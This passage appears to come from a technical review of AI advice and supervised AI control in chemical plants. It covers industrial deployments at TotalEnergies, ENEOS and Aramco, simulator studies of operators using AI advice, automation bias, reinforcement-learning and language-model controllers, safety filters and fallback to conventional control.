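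Evonik also claims a cut of more than 8.8% in carbon dioxide emissions and projects that long-term savings could be 9% to 18%. Chemical Processing reports that the company is developing a way to transfer the AI's results automatically to the plant's control systems. That would be supervised AI control unless an operator still had to approve each change.

A separate Evonik project in Singapore is at an earlier stage. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in which models from Imubit, an industrial AI company, estimate how long a catalyst will last and compare operating strategies. Operators and engineers receive the results, but the software does not control the process. The companies plan to measure baseline performance during the pilot, which should make any later claims of savings easier to test.

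### Honeywell's warnings before the alarm

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant, which is built on the company's own DCS, forecasts upsets before they trigger an alarm. The most detailed accounts of its use come from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, where it advises operators of a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. A drop in steam pressure at the refinery can stop a compressor and shut down the coker.

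Honeywell (2025) said the assistant forecast five events in the pilot, an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. The IChemE Safety Centre allows an operator about ten minutes to deal with an alarm, so a 12-minute warning could leave time for a full response before the alarm sounds. A TotalEnergies engineer said in Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) that operators chose to use the time to shut off less important equipment and keep the compressor running.

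The warning time varies between accounts. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. In Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), another TotalEnergies engineer, Thomas Klein, gives 10 to 18 minutes for the steam forecasts and says that operators had acted on at least two of them. None of these accounts gives the number of false warnings or missed pressure drops. False warnings are also hard to identify once operators act on them, because if the pressure holds, nobody can be sure that it would have dropped. A plant could avoid this problem by first recording the forecasts for some months without showing them to operators.

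Klein reported that two other forecasting models were each about 75% accurate. One predicted when the unit's coke drums would be ready to switch between filling and emptying, but TotalEnergies dropped it because switching also depends on conditions outside the model. The other predicted when the heater tubes would need cleaning, and Klein considered it promising. The cleaning cycle lasts about a month and the model updates every two hours, so staff have time to notice and correct a poor forecast.

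The pilot also included guidance on individual alarms, in which the software uses past alarms, earlier responses and plant diagrams to suggest what worked before. TotalEnergies applied it to more than 300 of the coker's tags (labelled instruments and signals), and its experts checked and approved the guidance. Klein found it most valuable for new operators. Expert approval reduces the risk of a plausible but wrong instruction, but someone has to repeat the review whenever a change to the plant makes an old response unsuitable.

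Honeywell put the assistant on general sale in March 2026 (Honeywell, 2026). The evidence for it still comes from the company, from its customers' presentations at Honeywell events and from press reports, not from a controlled study.

### Language models and troubleshooting agents

Language models extend this kind of advice to questions nobody prepared for. An operator could ask why the reactor is heating up, and the software could search procedures, maintenance records and earlier incidents for an answer. Automation World reports that Honeywell's assistant already uses language models to analyse a site's accumulated knowledge and warn operators of developing problems.

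ControlRooms, an American company, divides the work among four AI agents. According to its announcement in Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, one agent looks for unusual patterns across thousands of instruments, and another suggests remedies from engineering documents and operating procedures. A third records operators' spoken or written observations, and a fourth drafts the summary for the next shift. The company says that its technology is in use at more than 30 plants and that the agents improve with every alert and operator's note. This learning could also preserve mistakes, since an operator's note that wrongly blames a pump for an upset may support the same wrong diagnosis months later.

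ControlRooms does not compare operators with and without the agents. Its main financial example is one customer's projection of $25 million in additional earnings by 2030.

Published research has examined a narrower part of the problem, giving software an accurate picture of the plant. *PlantGraphExpert* (2026) presents a tool as a foundation for decision support. The tool is based on a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. Users can trace the flow through the plant, examine the parts of a control loop and see which physical and chemical effects influence a reading. An adviser that could consult such a graph would be less likely to recommend operating a valve on the wrong pipe, but the graph would have to match the current plant, including temporary changes.

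Honeywell has since gone beyond advice, announcing Experion Cognition for the chemical producer Borouge International in June 2026 (Honeywell, 2026). The system's AI agents act on the operator's behalf to help resolve abnormal conditions. If their actions take effect without approval, this is supervised AI control. In the review *AI in chemical engineering*, university and Siemens researchers write that autonomous operation is still largely at the research stage and that AI that supports existing engineering practice has more near-term value (Chew, Andersson et al., 2026). They say the main obstacle is reliable deployment, which requires plants to validate and monitor an AI model as they would any other engineered system.

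## What experiments found when operators received AI advice

Once a plant has installed an AI adviser, its staff rarely find out how operators would have managed without it. In a simulator, researchers can find out by giving two groups of operators the same upset and only one group the advice. The fullest experiments of this kind for a chemical process come from Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems, an EU-funded research project whose members built the formaldehyde-plant adviser described above.

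### Four groups in a simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the design. They divided the 92 participants, mostly master's students, equally into four groups:

- White alarms: paper procedures, and every alarm in the same colour.
- Coloured alarms: paper procedures, and alarms in yellow, orange or red according to priority.
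- On-screen procedures: coloured alarms, and procedures on the display instead of on paper.
- AI advice: the same display, plus the AI's suggestion box.

The last two groups differed only in the suggestion box, so comparing them isolates the effect of the AI.

Participants watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes and then ran three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. The first was the pressure-control failure described earlier, the second was the loss of the main nitrogen supply, and the third was the cooling failure, with an alarm flood. Everyone ran them in that order, so practice and fatigue may explain part of any difference between scenarios, but they do not affect comparisons between groups in the same scenario.

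The simulator logged each action. Participants also filled in NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire that asks about factors such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration. The researchers measured situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next, by having participants rate themselves after each scenario and having an observer question them during it.

### Faster responses, similar failure rates

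Amazu and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 87 of the participants. The table compares the group with AI advice to the group with on-screen procedures alone, and counts a difference only if it was statistically significant.

| | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | Faster with AI | Faster with AI | No difference |
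| Recovery | Faster with AI | Faster with AI | Not measured |
| Number of alarms | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No difference |
| Match with the values in the procedure | No difference | Closer with AI | No difference |
| Consequences for the plant | No difference | Milder with AI | No difference |
| Failure rate | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The adviser could detect a fault before the alarm sounded, which let its users respond sooner, and it also recommended what to do. The experiment can't separate the effects of early detection and recommendations, and an early warning alone might have saved some of the time.

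Nearly everyone coped with the pressure-control failure, so the AI had almost no operator failures to prevent in that scenario. The experiment shows that people can respond much faster without failing less often. Speed may still be valuable in a real plant. If the example reactor lost its cooling, an operator who started the standby pump a few minutes sooner might avoid a shutdown.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared people with and without AI advice, averaging their results over the scenarios. Those with AI advice reacted and recovered faster, followed procedures more closely and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were about the same. The paper reports 47 participants in total, but its group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48.

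The published paper also reverses the finding in Abbas and colleagues' preprint that overall performance was better without AI, and reports that it was better with AI. The published result agrees with the significance tests in the 2025 study. It is also more plausible, because the measure is based mainly on recovery time and the AI group recovered faster. However, this means that the improvement in overall performance is largely the same gain in speed counted again.

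### What helped in the alarm flood

When the cooling failed, the only significant difference was that people with AI advice acknowledged more alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that participants' settings strayed further from the AI's values in this scenario and that their workload rose. The best cooling-water temperature kept moving up and down, so following the advice meant repeatedly entering new values while other alarms arrived.

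Abbas and colleagues suggest that in such conditions either the AI should act alone or the operator should handle the upset. Their RL agent restored the process without help in simulation, but they did not test it under human supervision, so the result doesn't show that supervised AI control would have worked better.

Colouring the alarms, a much simpler aid, made more difference. Significantly fewer people failed with coloured alarms than with white ones, and those with coloured alarms kept the reactor under control for longer. "Response time" in this scenario records how long the participant held off overheating, so longer is better, although Amazu and colleagues treat the longer times with coloured alarms as a drawback. They also report that observers saw people with white alarms choose between them by trial and error and sometimes follow the wrong procedure first.

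Moving the procedures from paper to the screen shortened the response to the pressure-control failure but did not significantly change the failure rate in any scenario.

The 2025 study also estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression. For the two harder scenarios, they gave these results:

| | Nitrogen failure: network | Nitrogen failure: regression | Cooling failure: network | Cooling failure: regression |
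|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alarms | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Coloured alarms | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| AI advice | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

For the cooling failure, AI advice ranks third in the network and first in the regression. The regression codes the groups as steps from 1 to 4 with a single coefficient, so it tends to show success rising steadily as aids are added. The network is probably the better guide here because it can give each combination of group and scenario its own rate. But the network's gap between on-screen procedures and AI advice amounts to about one person in a group of 21, and the wider gap between coloured alarms and AI advice could also be chance in groups of this size.

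The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. The study included nearly 100 statistical tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, about five would come out significant even if no aid had any effect. The evidence for gains in speed from AI advice is strong enough to meet this objection. The evidence that coloured alarms affected failures is weaker (p = 0.034), although designers of alarm systems would expect this effect.

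In the alarm flood, participants with white alarms gave an average rating of 2.2 for help in telling priorities apart, while the other groups gave 3.6 to 4.1. Amazu and colleagues give the top of the scale as 5 in one place and 7 in another. Ratings of the procedures did not differ significantly between participants who had AI advice and those who had only on-screen procedures.

### Less effort, and perhaps less awareness

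Most worryingly, Abbas and colleagues found that the group with AI advice scored lower on both measures of situation awareness. They write in their abstract and conclusion that awareness increased, but report the opposite in their results and discussion. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report the same trade-off in their paper on the adviser's design, and warn that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on the system's guidance.

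A participant who follows a shortened procedure can restore the tank's pressure without working out why it fell. Eye-tracking data showed that participants with AI advice focused more on the suggestion box than on the procedures. This is harmless while the advice is right, but if the advice stops or becomes wrong, the operator may have to diagnose the fault from the beginning.

However, the scores may partly reflect different questions asked at different times, which weakens the evidence for the fall. During the scenario, the observer asked people without AI which alarm they should check first and why it had sounded. For people with AI, the questions on the sheet were what the advice was about and whether it was clear what they had to do. The AI group also got the first question as early as the second minute, while most others got theirs around the sixth.

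The self-rating has another problem. Amazu and colleagues calculate it like this:

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how unstable, complex and changeable the situation seems. Supply is the attention a person brings to it, including concentration and spare capacity. Suppose someone without advice scores 15 for understanding, 14 for demand and 20 for supply, for a total of 21. With advice, the same person might still score 15 for understanding, but 11 for demand and 15 for supply because the task takes less concentration. The total drops to 19, although the person understands the plant just as well.

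Abbas and colleagues also do not report a significance test for each difference between the groups. It is plausible that AI advice reduces awareness, but this is not established and needs a better test.

Body measurements partly support the finding of lower workload. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, examined data from 41 participants. Pupils were smaller with AI advice, at about 3.3 mm compared with 3.5 to 3.6 mm, a significant difference after adjusting for each person's baseline. Pupils widen with mental effort, so the researchers interpreted this as a lighter mental load. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance showed no significant difference.

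Pupils also react to light, and the two groups were looking at different parts of the screen. Even if the smaller pupils reflect less effort, the advice may have spared people needless work, or they may have been less engaged with the plant. Abbas and colleagues mention both possibilities.

### How people used the advice

Participants did not always use the AI suggestion box. Amazu and colleagues report that several did not notice a suggestion at first, and some skipped crucial steps while following one. Many preferred the on-screen procedures. Others turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a full procedure.

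Some participants tried to follow both at once. Much of the information appeared in both places, and participants sometimes got confused or thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the AI. They also abandoned correct actions because they had no feedback on whether the actions were working. A tank can take minutes to regain pressure, for example, so operators see little early sign of success. A "what if" display like the one proposed for this adviser might have helped them continue.

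The observers recommend that operators try their own judgement first and open the AI's suggestion only if they need it. This would keep operators practised in diagnosis, but it would give up much of the head start that made the AI group faster. The delay may not matter for a fault that develops over an hour, but it could use up the minutes an operator needs when a reactor has lost its cooling.

Abbas and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI and how clear its explanations were. People who reported more trust reacted faster, and those who found the AI easier to understand showed better awareness when the observer questioned them. These are correlations, so they don't show that better explanations improve awareness. A participant who already understood the process would also find the advice easier to follow.

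People who thought it important to check the AI's suggestions opened more plant displays and looked at each point for longer. Participants who departed further from the AI's suggested values took longer to recover the process. One participant ignored the AI, failed, and still gave it a higher trust score than a participant who had followed it. Abbas and colleagues think this person concluded that following the advice would have worked better. Trust scores collected afterwards can therefore differ from how much someone relied on the system.

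They also compared six participants in detail. The one with the least industry experience followed only the AI's procedure, while the one with the most relied on the ordinary procedures. If that pattern held among real operators, AI advice would most influence the people least able to spot its mistakes, but six people are far too few to establish the pattern.

### Predicting a correct response from behaviour

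The 2025 study also examined whether the plant's own records could be used to tell that an operator was about to fail. Eye trackers are impractical on a normal shift, but a DCS already records alarms and operators' actions. Amazu and colleagues trained their Bayesian network on the scenario, the participant's group, and behaviour such as how many alarms the participant acknowledged and how many plant displays they opened.

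The network classified 89.5% of runs correctly. This was an improvement over always predicting success, which would have been right 72% of the time because participants failed in about 23 of every 82 runs. The network identified 18 of those 23 failures, missing more than a fifth, and wrongly predicted failure in three or four of the 59 successful runs.

The number of alarms was the most informative item, followed by the scenario. But the count covers the whole run, and a plant that is getting out of control produces more alarms, so the count is partly a result of the failure rather than a predictor of it. A tool for live use would have to predict failure from the first few minutes of data, while the operator could still be helped.

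In the network, reaction time carried no useful information about success. This fits the group comparisons, in which AI advice made people react faster without significantly reducing their failures. Acting early helps only if the action is right and the operator can keep control afterwards.

When the researchers added the questionnaires to their regression, self-rated situation awareness became the strongest predictor of success. That would make any loss of awareness from AI advice more serious. However, participants filled in the questionnaire after the scenario, and someone who had just watched a reactor overheat would probably rate their own understanding low.

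### Automation bias: when the advice is wrong

None of these experiments tested deliberately wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's values as optimal and measured human error as the distance from them. A participant with good reason to doubt the AI would have scored worse for acting on that doubt. The results therefore show how useful correct advice can be, but not whether people would catch the AI's mistakes.

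The main danger is automation bias, which takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows an automated system although other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Suppose the example reactor's temperature sensor reads too high and the AI recommends more cooling. An operator who follows the advice without checking a separate gauge, which shows a normal 80 °C, makes this error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, as when the cooling pump fails, the AI gives no warning, and the operator overlooks the falling water flow.

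Researchers have studied errors of commission with AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a spacecraft cabin. The task is similar to running a chemical plant, in that the participant keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits while an automated aid diagnoses faults such as leaks and stuck valves. Participants can check each diagnosis against the system's readings, so researchers can count how many of the necessary checks they make. At some point the aid gives a wrong diagnosis.

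*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 people received diagnoses from an automated aid. Participants generally checked the diagnoses less than they needed to, and those who followed the wrong diagnosis tended to be the ones who had checked least, though incomplete checking did not always lead to an error. To encourage checking, the researchers exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training. These participants later checked the aid more thoroughly, but the researchers caution that such training may not remove the risk completely.

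*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared aids that automated different amounts of the work. All the aids improved performance when they were right, but automation bias appeared with all of them. A designer therefore can't assume that operators will avoid uncritically accepting an AI's diagnosis just because the AI only names the fault and leaves the choice of action to them.

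Their second experiment examined how the bias develops and found that a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a period of reliable operation did. It also suggested three routes to an error of commission: a person may not look at the contradicting evidence, may look but dismiss it, or may look without taking it in. Training people to do more checking directly addresses only the first. Because people can look without taking the evidence in, a log showing that an operator opened the right display does not prove that the operator noticed what was on it.

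A trial of AI advice for a chemical plant would need to include wrong diagnoses as well as correct ones, and more participants than the formaldehyde groups had. If none of 21 participants followed a piece of wrong advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 13%. The trial would also need experienced operators, whose results could differ from students' in either direction. Operators know their plant and may recognise a diagnosis that makes no sense. But they may also have seen the AI be right for months, and so may trust it too much. An afternoon experiment with students can't reproduce that experience.

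## How an AI controller runs a process under supervision

Under supervised AI control, the AI acts without a person approving each action first, so engineers have to test the controller before they connect it and restrict what it can do once it is running. The best-documented plant examples use reinforcement learning (RL).

### How a controller learns

An RL controller needs information about the process (the state), a set of changes it can make (the actions) and a score for the result (the reward). *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes a controller trained on a rig with three water tanks at the Japanese automation company Yokogawa. Water runs from the top tank through the middle one to the bottom one. The controller had to fill the bottom tank to 30% and hold it there, using only the valve that feeds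 the top tank.

The state consisted of three levels, two flows and the valve position. Every two seconds, the controller could leave the valve alone or move it by 1 or 3 percentage points in either direction. It then received this reward:

reward = 0.1 × (30 − |level − 30|)

A level of exactly 30% earned 3 points, 10% earned 1 point and an empty tank earned nothing. Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 moves. After 30 trials, or about four hours, the controller had learned to open the valve fully at the start and begin closing it before the level reached 30%.

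Closing the valve early pays off only later, so the controller has to take future rewards into account. It does this with a value function, which estimates the total reward it can expect from a given state:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of [reward + γ × V(s′)]

Here s is the current state, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the example reactor earns 100 points an hour in normal running and γ is 0.9 per hour. Normal running is worth 100 + 90 + 81 and so on, or 1,000 points. When the cooling water warms, lowering the setpoint to 78 °C might cut the next hour's reward to 87 but let the reactor run normally afterwards, for a total of 87 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 987. Staying at 80 °C might earn the full 100 but lead to a state worth only 600, because the valve is about to reach its limit, for a total of 100 + 0.9 × 600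 = 640. The controller therefore lowers the setpoint.

*A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) finds that most recent work on continuous control uses actor-critic methods. These methods train two functions together. The critic learns to estimate the value of each action, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

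RL usually needs far more trials than real equipment allows. The algorithm on the tank rig needed fewer because it limits how much each update changes the controller's behaviour. Yokogawa's version for plants, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), must also handle many valves. If each of ten valves has five possible moves, there are nearly ten million combinations. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) addresses this problem in a plant simulator with a related algorithm that breaks the set of actions into smaller parts.

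On the tank rig, the trained controller settled the level in 82 seconds, compared with 208 for a conventional controller. But it then held the level at an average of 31.4% instead of 30%, while the conventional controller held it at 29.96%. Takami and colleagues also tried a version that read the instruments once per move instead of four times, and it never held the level reliably.

### What each method can guarantee

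The conventional controller on the rig used PID control, the standard method in process plants. The valve formula given earlier for the example reactor is a common form of PID control, and the summed part of that formula explains why the conventional controller's average was more accurate.

The other usual method is model predictive control (MPC), which plants often call advanced process control. At each step, it uses a model of the process to predict the effects of different sequences of moves, and picks the sequence that best meets its objective while keeping the predicted values within limits. It makes the first move in that sequence and repeats the calculation.

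| | PID | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it chooses an action | A formula based on the error | An optimisation at every step, using a process model | A rule learned in advance |
| What engineers can guarantee | No lasting error, if the loop is stable and the valve has room to move | Predicted values within limits, if any sequence of moves achieves this | With standard methods, no fixed limit |
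| What undermines it | Long delays, and limits on other readings | A wrong model | A poor reward, or conditions absent from training |

Bloor and colleagues distinguish statistical safety, in which a controller respects a limit on average, from hard safety, in which it respects the limit at every step. Process plants typically need hard safety, both while the controller learns and once it is in use. Standard reinforcement learning provides neither kind of safety, and the usual methods for adding limits to it mostly provide the statistical kind.

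RL is attractive mainly because it can work where a good model is hard to write or too slow to optimise. Yokogawa (2022) says that PID works poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and that advanced process control works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in raw materials. Yokogawa has an interest in this claim because it sells the RL alternative, but operators at many plants do have to take over from conventional controllers by hand.

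Bloor and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning (RL) mainly for choosing setpoints, with proven controllers underneath to keep the process stable. They also report that its use in industry still lags behind its success in simulation.

### A reward that favours the temperature limit

Suppose the example reactor's SIS trips at 90 °C and its output rises in proportion to the reaction rate, which doubles every 10 °C. An engineer might reward the controller only for production:

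reward per hour = 100 × 2^((T − 80)/10)

A trip stops production, so the controller learns to stay below 90 °C. But every degree below that earns more than the last, so the best policy is to run as close to 90 °C as the controller can manage. To prevent this, the engineer can subtract a term that grows as the margin, 90 − T, shrinks below 10 °C:

reward per hour = 100 × 2^((T − 80)/10) − 2 × (10 − margin)²

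| Temperature | Margin | Production only | With the margin term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 10 °C | 100 | 100 |
| 82 °C | 8 °C | 115 | 107 |
| 85 °C | 5 °C | 141 | 91 |
| 89 °C | 1 °C | 187 | 25 |

The best temperature is now about 82 °C. If the engineer doubles the weight on the margin term from 2 to 4, it falls to about 81 °C. The weight therefore determines how much margin the reactor has when the cooling fails.

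Penalizing the controller for each trip might not be enough. If running at 89 °C caused one trip every 100 hours and each trip deducted 5,000 points, the average penalty would be 50 points an hour. The controller would still net 137 points an hour, more than the 100 it earns at 80 °C, and each trip would be a demand on the SIS. Bloor and colleagues point out that, in general, suitable penalties are hard to find and don't strictly enforce a limit. A limit that the controller must never cross therefore has to be enforced outside the reward.

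### The ENEOS distillation column

In the longest-running example, an AI controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The business belonged to JSR when the project began and is now ENEOS Materials. The column runs on waste heat from other processes, supplemented with steam. Because the supply of waste heat varies and rain can cool the column suddenly, operators were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level. The plant had tried and failed to automate this with its distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control.

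According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS chose this column because it did not want to replace conventional control that already worked. FKDPP sets the two valves directly instead of choosing setpoints for the ordinary control loops.

The team trained the controller on a simulator built from the plant's design information. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, written by a Yokogawa executive, says this took about 30 learning trials. The team then tested the controller on past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it would have handled problems. They repeated the test with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the controller's instructions.

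For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS. Control Global calls this a human-in-the-loop phase, but by the do-nothing test it was AI advice. The phase showed how the controller's choices worked on the real column while operators could still reject them, but it could not fully show how the controller would behave by itself, because operators did not enter the actions they disliked.

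The engineers then connected the controller to the DCS. Fixed rules limited its actions, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. (An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold.) The engineers also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators never took over manually, and all the product met specification. The companies had set a minimum of 30 days, and the run ended because the plant was due to shut down for maintenance.

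The test continued after the shutdown and lasted about a year in all, during which outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. A company manager quoted by Control Global, in coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, said that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without any problems caused by the AI model. How much this record proves about rare accidents is a question for the safety argument.

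The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual operation (Yokogawa, 2023). According to a footnote, the figure covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's steam, the column as a whole would save 10%. The comparison also doesn't show that RL saves 40% more than a good conventional controller, because this column didn't have one.

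In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of FKDPP's inventors, says that operators still need to monitor the column from the control room, as they do with PID control. They can also stop the AI, and engineers decide when to revise it. The controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the plant's staff would like to narrow that to about 2%.

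### Fadhili and Borouge

Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP to a larger process at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several AI agents together control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with an amine solvent, then regenerates the solvent with steam. Using too much solvent or steam wastes energy, but using too little could leave acid gas in the product.

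Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that engineers first tested the agents in a simulator against a wide range of disturbances, and checked how they behaved near operating limits. They then introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time and left the DCS's safety functions and interlocks intact. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, but doesn't describe the baseline. A detailed evaluation is still under way. Operators intervene by hand much less often than before, but Yokogawa doesn't list the tasks they still do.

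Borouge is trying to automate the handling of abnormal situations, which is harder than automating steady running. In August 2025 it announced a proof of concept with Yokogawa at its Ruwais site in Abu Dhabi (Borouge, 2025), and by January 2026 it had completed a separate trial with Honeywell in live production. Based on the Honeywell results, Borouge estimates that the technology could bring up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. The company has not yet decided how widely to use it.

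Honeywell planned to sell the system, Experion Cognition, from the third quarter of 2026. The software makes recommendations and automated decisions, so it may combine AI advice with supervised AI control. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward “autonomous control rooms” with Borouge Pilot* (2026) reports that the software's early warnings give operators time to intervene or let the automated system respond. Neither Honeywell nor Borouge says which decisions need an operator's approval.

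### Language models as controllers

A language model needs no training on the particular plant, which could make it quicker to deploy than RL. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) report that a controller based on a language model performed about as well as PID. The controller needed a loop that checked its output and prompted it again, and it sometimes failed to follow instructions or approximated the process equations too crudely.

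In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) tested a language model on a simulated distillation column. Every five minutes, the model set new purity targets, and a model predictive controller (MPC) steered the column toward them. Rosenthal compared the total error over time under this arrangement with that under MPC alone, at 16 operating points away from the column's normal conditions. The table gives the 95th percentile of this error, which reflects the worst runs.

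| Task | Language model with MPC | MPC alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the column to its target purity | 58.6 | 162.1 |
| Keep it there after the feed changes | 3.90 | 0.38 |

The language model had less than half of MPC's error when moving the column to its target, but about ten times MPC's error when holding it there. A second language model also handled disturbances worse than MPC, and it completed only 33 of 800 runs on the first task. Rosenthal therefore recommends MPC for routine regulation and a language model only when the plant needs new targets. In the example reactor, the model would plan a change of product, while the ordinary temperature loop would handle a rise in cooling-water temperature.

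Many of the worst runs went wrong because, as the column drifted away from its specification, the language model started proposing the drifted purity as the new target. This happened in 6 of 10 runs at one operating point. After the failure was found, Rosenthal changed one line of the prompt, and it happened in none of the later runs.

### Limits on values and rates of change

The simplest protection is to limit what the controller can request. Engineers might let the AI set the example reactor's temperature between 76 °C and 82 °C and change the setpoint by at most 0.5 °C every five minutes. Lowering it from 80 °C to 78 °C would take 20 minutes, which is fast enough for the hot-afternoon example, where the valve reaches its limit within the hour. A mistaken rise from 80 °C to 82 °C would also take 20 minutes, giving an operator some time to notice.

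Fixed limits don't account for conditions. A setpoint of 82 °C may be safe in winter and unsafe when the cooling valve is already almost fully open. Engineers could add a rule that blocks any increase while the valve is more than 80% open, but they would have to anticipate each such combination.

The AI can also adjust a procedure that people can read. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to tune conventional operating recipes, so engineers can inspect the resulting steps before anyone runs them.

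### Filters that replace unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each proposed action and replaces any that appears unsafe. The filter in Rosenthal's experiment copies the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed target, and checks whether it stays within nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valves. If the copy breaks any limit, the filter keeps the last target that passed.

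The filter reduced the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77 at the operating point where the language model tended to follow the drift. But it did not stop the drift from starting, because each small change looked safe for the next 30 minutes. By the time the filter intervened, the last accepted target had drifted too. In one case, the language model then tried to return to the original specification, and the filter rejected the move as physically infeasible.

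The filter also blocked normal operation. Of its 590 interventions, 534 occurred because a purity target sat exactly on one of the filter's limits, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. In 221 interventions, the filter had no effect because it replaced the correct target with the same target. At one operating point, all 50 runs stopped at the first step because the filter rejected the specification and had no earlier target to use. The equivalent mistake on the example reactor, which normally runs at 80 °C, would be to set its upper limit at 80 °C.

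A real plant would pose two further problems. The filter made its forecasts with an exact copy of the simulated column, but any model of a real plant contains errors. It also treated the feed as constant after each check, and a real feed can change. On the example reactor, a filter that treated the cooling-water temperature as constant could approve a setpoint that became unsafe as the water warmed.

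In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn the filter itself, so they do not need an accurate plant model. The filter keeps the form of a standard optimisation problem, which lets them formally certify that it stays safe. Their evidence comes from numerical tests, so the filter's value on a chemical plant remains unknown.

### Falling back to conventional control

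If the AI stops working or an operator switches it off, something else has to control the process. When the AI only chooses setpoints, the ordinary loops keep running, but engineers have to decide which setpoint those loops should use. Suppose the AI raises the example reactor's setpoint to 82 °C and then loses its connection. Holding that setpoint would keep the reactor hot even if the cooling water warmed, so gradually returning it to 80 °C or below would be safer.

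When the AI moves the valves directly, a lost connection could leave them stuck in their last positions. The DCS therefore needs to detect the loss and start another controller from the current valve positions, since a sudden change in those positions could upset the process.

Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that plant staff at Yokkaichi told the company they can stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation. For this column, that used to mean operators adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. The fallback therefore depends on operators' ability to do a job they now rarely practise.

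### Unfamiliar inputs and model drift

An RL controller produces an action for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. If the example reactor's controller was trained with cooling water between 10 °C and 28 °C, its response at 33 °C is an extrapolation. The plant can check each input against the training range and switch to the fallback when an input is outside that range.

Checking each input separately misses unusual combinations. Cold cooling water and a nearly full-open valve may each be familiar, but together they suggest that deposits are blocking heat transfer. The formaldehyde-plant adviser's conflict measure, which tests whether readings make sense together, could also detect such mismatches.

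Controllers that learn from historical data have a related weakness. Bloor and colleagues explain that such a controller has to estimate the results of actions the plant never took, and tends to choose actions whose costs it has underestimated. Conservative Q-learning counters this by raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions. This makes the controller more cautious but doesn't guarantee that it will stay within a limit.

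A plant can also change over time as catalysts lose activity, deposits build up and maintenance crews replace equipment. Eventually the controller's training may no longer match the plant, a problem engineers call model drift. Engineers can look for drift by comparing the plant's response to each action with the simulator's prediction. If the difference keeps growing, they need to update the simulator and retrain the controller.

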